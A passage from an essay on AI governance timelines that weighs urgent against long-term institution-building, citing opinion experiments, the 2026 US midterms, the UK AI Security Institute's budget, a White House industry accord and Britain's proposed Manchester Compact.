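The calculation treats a project as worthless if the upheaval comes first. That is correct if the upheaval is extinction, or if the project is a rule that applies only to today's chatbots, but it is wrong for institutions that people will need during and after the upheaval. Suppose AI transforms the economy in year eight, and courts need 15 years to gain enough experience to handle the disputes that follow. A country that starts now will have such courts seven years after the transformation, instead of the 15 years it would take if it waited for the transformation before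 starting.

Long-term work can also be useful before it is finished. An official three years into a ten-year career path can already understand a safety report, and diplomats still negotiating a treaty know whom to call in a crisis. Quick measures often depend on such slow preparation. A minister can sign an order to withdraw a dangerous AI model in a day, but only if somebody knows which model is dangerous. Governments similarly relied on the IAEA's existing staff after Chernobyl.

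Waiting for better forecasts will not solve the problem. Ord thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to clear until the events arrive, when governments will be able to manage little more than "knee-jerk responses". He compares a minister who picks the most convenient date to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. In a later interview summarised by Robert Wiblin, Ord said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, and wanted governments to guard against that while building institutions and treaties that might take many years.

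The case for doing both urgent and long-term work is strong where money is the main cost. The British government spends well over a trillion pounds a year, so it could afford a long project with a one-in-five chance of being ready in time. Skilled people are scarcer. An engineer who spends this month testing an AI model cannot also spend it writing a standard for 2035, and in a field where most people expect upheaval soon, engineers will put off writing the standard.

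There are signs that people working on AI risk are already planning over shorter horizons. Ord sees many more appeals for projects aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, and suspects that specialists may now be planning as if AI will arrive early, rather than just guarding against that possibility. He once made a similar mistake. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and for a while he thought there was no time for another. He now thinks that a one-in-five chance of being too late was a poor reason not to write it. He also recalls that about ten years ago AI governance was a field that one colleague, Allan Dafoe, was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete to consult them. If Dafoe had expected AI to transform the world by 2020, he would have had little reason to begin. However, this is one success that Ord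 chose to mention, and attempts to found fields that never grew tend to go unreported.

*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a rough research note also from Forethought, tries to quantify this choice by comparing worlds in which AI fully automates AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045. By its two estimates, the future would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if this happened in 2035 instead of 2027, provided that AI does not take over, mainly because a slower change makes it harder for a small group to seize power. Someone who could cut the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points there. The note concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can act at once probably meet this condition, while funders, who need time to set up organisations and train people, should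 plan for about 2035. The inputs are acknowledged guesses, but this division of labour does not depend on the exact numbers, because funding and training new staff takes longer than having an expert write a memo.

### Telling people that AI is close

Politicians also need public support, and campaigners often assume that people will demand action once they know how close a danger is. Menon and Zhang's 2024 experiment with arrival dates of 2026, 2030 and 2060 tested this assumption too. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines did not generally increase the 2,440 participants' support for job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. People who heard any of the dates worried more about unemployment than the control group did, but wanted the same policies.

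Of the dates taken separately, only 2060 significantly increased worry about losing work, according to UC Merced. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more believable than a warning of imminent disruption. If so, campaigners could persuade fewer people by naming a very near date than a distant one.

The experiment is a limited guide to AI governance. It dealt with jobs, and most of its policies were ways to cope with unemployment, so we cannot infer whether people would support a safety regulator or a treaty. Fewer Americans expected AI to reduce jobs in 2024 than do now. And a single paragraph from a stranger may not change people's beliefs about the date. If it doesn't, we could not learn from the experiment what they would want if they did believe it.

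Another worry is that talk of extinction distracts people from problems AI is already causing. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more than catastrophe did.

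These results suggest that people can worry about 2026 and 2040 at once. Institutions may find this harder because committees have limited sittings and testing bodies have limited numbers of testers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, notes that the experiments don't show how existential warnings affect official agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. Researchers would have to test this with budgets and meeting records instead of questionnaires.

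### Fatalism and demand for action

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after a talk at Harvard by Soares, the AI safety campaigner who has stopped saving for retirement. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. If fear made people fatalistic, their interest in preventing extinction should have fallen, but the share who strongly agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent.

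The audience became both more frightened and more supportive of prevention, which is weak evidence against fatalism. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about extinction, one of the researchers gave it, and agreeing with a statement doesn't commit anyone to act. The question also told respondents to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. A person could therefore answer 70 percent and still think that interference would work, which is very different from the nuclear despair of the 1980s. In Billet's survey, too, people who felt they had some influence over the end of the world were more supportive of drastic action.

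Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much larger sample of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found limited knowledge of AI, widespread pessimism about its effect on work and substantial demand for government action on AI and jobs. They also recorded whether participants signed petitions on Change.org, which takes slightly more effort than answering a survey question.

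Voters and politicians may want different kinds of action. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often thought that technology helped workers do their jobs, and they favoured long-term policies. The constituents were more likely to expect technology to replace workers, and they preferred different policies. This fits the idea that people who expect less disruption plan further ahead. But politicians are better educated and better paid than most of their constituents, and either difference could explain both their optimism and their preference for long-term policies.

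*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), a trial at Cornell University registered in June, may help separate these explanations. The researchers plan to show 1,500 people one of three short videos, about how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated economic theorem. They will then measure support for redistribution and AI regulation, and let participants opt in to improving their skills. If people who watch the video about replacement choose training more often, their horizons have probably not shortened. The researchers have not yet posted results in the trial registry. Because the videos do not mention dates or catastrophe, the trial can show how expecting job losses affects support for regulation, but it does not test the effect of expecting a catastrophe.

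### AI in the 2026 midterms

Elections give better evidence than surveys because their results have consequences. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56 percent of American voters in a November 2026 NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 40 of them against the industry.

Super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, had spent $72.3 million on AI by then. Groups that wanted light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted more safeguards spent $44.4 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the industry's groups had already started to change tactics before the vote as they faced a backlash from both parties. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed then lost, according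 to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). All 11 candidates whom two groups critical of the industry had targeted also lost.

It is hard to say how much AI had to do with these defeats. Democrats won both houses of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost anyway, and campaign groups like to target candidates who are already in trouble. The votes on data centres are clearer, but a resident can oppose a data centre over noise, water use or electricity bills without any view on where AI is heading.

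The ballot measures also take effect quickly and add almost no governance capacity, because blocking a building does not train officials or give regulators access to models. The elections gave legislators a strong reason to act on AI before the next vote in 2028. They could do that by creating a regulator, but they could also pass a ban, which takes a week to write.

### The UK AI Security Institute

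Britain's AI Security Institute is the best recent example of urgency producing a lasting body. Britain founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute to test advanced AI models. Within three years it had become an internationally recognised centre of expertise, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

The institute is not yet secure. In 2025, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it as a directorate of a government department, so ministers could close it without a vote in Parliament. The IAEA, by contrast, has a statute with no end date. The institute is also not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. The committee warns that this arrangement does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents or any action when the institute and a company disagree about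 safety.

Budgets show how far ahead the government was planning. In October 2025, the department then responsible for the institute published its research plans up to 2030 (DSIT, 2025).

| Planned spending, £ million | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| ARIA, which funds speculative research | 184 | 220 | 300 | 300 | 400 |

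A four-year budget lets the institute offer people long-term jobs, which a task force funded for six months cannot do. But the department described the £60 million a year as enough to maintain current operations. At 2 percent annual inflation, that sum would buy about 6 percent less in the last year than in 2026/27.

If the department had expected AI to overturn everything by 2030, it should have concentrated its money on the institute and on the next year or two. Instead it planned to more than double spending on speculative research that might take decades to produce results, so its horizon had not shortened. A shortened horizon would have meant too much spending on emergencies. The department may have had the different problem of being too relaxed about AI, since its plans look like those of a department that expects AI to stay much as it is.

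The mood had changed a year later. The November 2026 Budget put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The government could spend this money quickly because it already had an institute that knew how to test models.

### The White House accord

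On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety with the Trump administration. It originally set no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

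These are the measures one would expect from people with a short planning horizon. The last deadline falls four months after the signing, so if the risk of an upheaval is 10 percent a year, there is a 97 percent chance that the deadline will come first. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company's deadline for hiring an auditor comes a month before the deadline for its own minimum standards, so the auditor may start with no standards to check the company against. None of the five commitments requires the government to hire or train anyone.

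The administration's politics explain the accord at least as well as its planning horizon does. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the signing, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Officials who opposed regulation could have signed the same accord even if they expected AI to develop slowly over a century.

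Promises made quickly can also grow into lasting institutions. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying that the controls should stop models from getting into technical systems "in unexpected ways". Engineers do not yet have an agreed way to verify that, and auditors who try will learn what a standard has to contain. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is also considering making the accord legally binding. That would make the audits of early 2027 the first stage of a regulator, but if the accord stays voluntary, the companies can drop the audits once public attention moves on.

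### Britain's Manchester Compact

British ministers heard repeated calls for an AI safety law in the autumn of 2026. In September, Parliament's human rights committee asked for such a law and a powerful oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). That month the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the chair of the Commons business committee by letter that the government was keeping all possible measures "under consideration". In November the business committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to see models before release or to halt their use.

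On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, instead proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which he hopes the G20 countries will adopt while Britain chairs the group in 2027. Under the compact, humans should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should tell governments and the public about risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. Britain will seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

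Burnham cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. The institute is due to publish proposed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

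A government that thinks a tipping point is near can have good reasons to start with an international compact, even though treaties are among the slowest measures to put in place. Leaders could sign a compact of four principles within a year, much sooner than they could conclude a treaty with inspectors. Starting abroad also makes sense for Britain because most of the companies that build the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, where British law does not reach.

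Waiting still makes it less likely that regulation will be in place before the upheaval. If the upheaval has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, and a law and a working regulator take five years, a government that starts now has a 59 percent chance of finishing in time. If it starts after a year of diplomacy, the chance is 53 percent. The Commons committee recommends working on domestic law and an international convention at the same time, which would avoid the delay if the civil service has enough people to do both.

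### Alarm, relief and dates that pass

Those who think urgency builds institutions can point to Britain. Concern about AI in 2023 produced a testing body, which in 2026 supplied the warning to the prime minister and is due to publish the standards that the G20 will discuss. In Parliament, the Commons business committee also responded to events. In October, after a week of whistleblower testimony and resignations over safety, it opened what it called a long-term inquiry (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Five weeks later it published the report on the ten gaps, the first of a planned series.

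But three years after the institute was founded, Britain still had no law on the most advanced AI. Alarm seems to have led ministers to act where they could do so alone, but to have done little to get a bill through Parliament. Alarm can also fade once governments appear to have acted. After the test-ban treaty of 1963, the American antinuclear movement collapsed even though tests continued underground. An accord that puts an auditor in every AI company could similarly reassure voters before the auditors have found anything.

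People who name a date for the upheaval risk a sharper loss of support. Kokotajlo once thought it as likely as not that AI would be able to do nearly all remote work by 2027. By the time he and others wrote *AI 2027*, he expected this to happen later and considered the 2027 scenario early but plausible. Many journalists reported the scenario as a firm prediction. In the essay for Forethought, Ord expects some people to declare the authors wrong when 2027 ends. He fears that by 2035 everyone who warned about AI could have lost influence because so many years had passed.

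Even a good forecast can be wrongly dismissed once its most likely year passes. In Kokotajlo's later forecast, the most likely year for AI to match top human experts is 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would happen by then. If 2028 passes without such AI, anyone who remembers only the year will probably think he was wrong. A careful listener would lose some confidence in a forecast like this, but not all of it. Someone might start out thinking that forecasters who put the chance of upheaval at 10 percent a year are as likely to be right as sceptics who put it at 1 percent. After five quiet years, they should still think there is a 38 percent chance that the forecasters are right, whereas someone who heard a promise of upheaval within five years will dismiss the forecasters entirely.

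Governments can protect their institutions from such disappointments by giving them work that matters whether or not the predicted date is right. For example, a body that investigates AI-assisted cyberattacks would still have a purpose in 2028, while a task force justified only by a forecast for 2027 would struggle to defend its budget, as the American civil defence agency did in quiet years.

Forecasts that put AI too far away also do damage, and recently they have been the more common error. Within five years, the expected wait for human-level AI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. Officials who trusted the older forecasts had no reason to start a 15-year project, and nobody mocked those officials when the forecasts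 turned out to be wrong.

### If AI will soon do the work

People who expect abundance also have a reason to neglect institutions that take years to build. If AI will soon be able to inspect models, draft standards and advise judges, training people for this work may seem wasteful. Suppose an official needs five years of training and would then work for 35. If AI takes over the job ten years from now, the official will work for only five. At the British government's discount rate of 3.5 percent, the present value of that career falls by more than three-quarters.

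In some cases waiting would be sensible. Suppose human experts starting now would need eight years to design a system for checking that countries comply with an AI treaty, and AI available in five years could do the job in one. A government that waits for the AI gets the system in year six, two years sooner than if it had started now. If the AI takes 12 years to arrive, the government gets the system in year 13, five years later than if it had started now. Since nobody knows when the AI will arrive, a government that can fund the work should start now and use AI to speed it up if it becomes available.

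The AI that can do a regulator's job will probably also be the AI that most needs regulating. The help would then arrive at the same time as the problem, and somebody would have to check whether the AI was honest before relying on it. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* predicts that institutions will be able to use more controllable AI labour if the change is slow, and notes that organisations could then employ as many AI workers as they could afford. But an organisation needs a budget, a mandate and a few people who can judge the AI workers' output, so on this view the official's five years before AI takes over are the most important of their career.

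AI would also speed up some parts of governance more than others. It could analyse incidents and draft rules in hours, but it could do less to speed up judges, who learn from real disputes, or rival governments, which have to decide to trust each other. If AI shortened a 15-year project to eight years, the chance of finishing before an upheaval would rise from 21 to 43 percent at the hazard rate used earlier.

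Abundance could even increase the need for institutions. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on advanced AI, considers an economy that grows rapidly while jobs disappear and a small group becomes enormously rich. AI companies have begun to sketch plans for sharing the gains, but the essay argues that they cannot settle the matter before the public has decided that it wants a new arrangement and before anyone knows whether the growth and job losses will come. If that is right, governments will have to design taxes and benefits during the change, and will need to have tax offices, statistics and experienced officials in place before it begins.

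The Commons committee uses a much more modest forecast of abundance to argue for regulation. It cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, which at the upper end would make the economy about £400 billion larger after ten years. It expects these gains only if people trust AI enough to use it, and thinks recent incidents have damaged that trust. A minister who believed these figures would have a reason to build a regulator now and keep funding it into the late 2030s.
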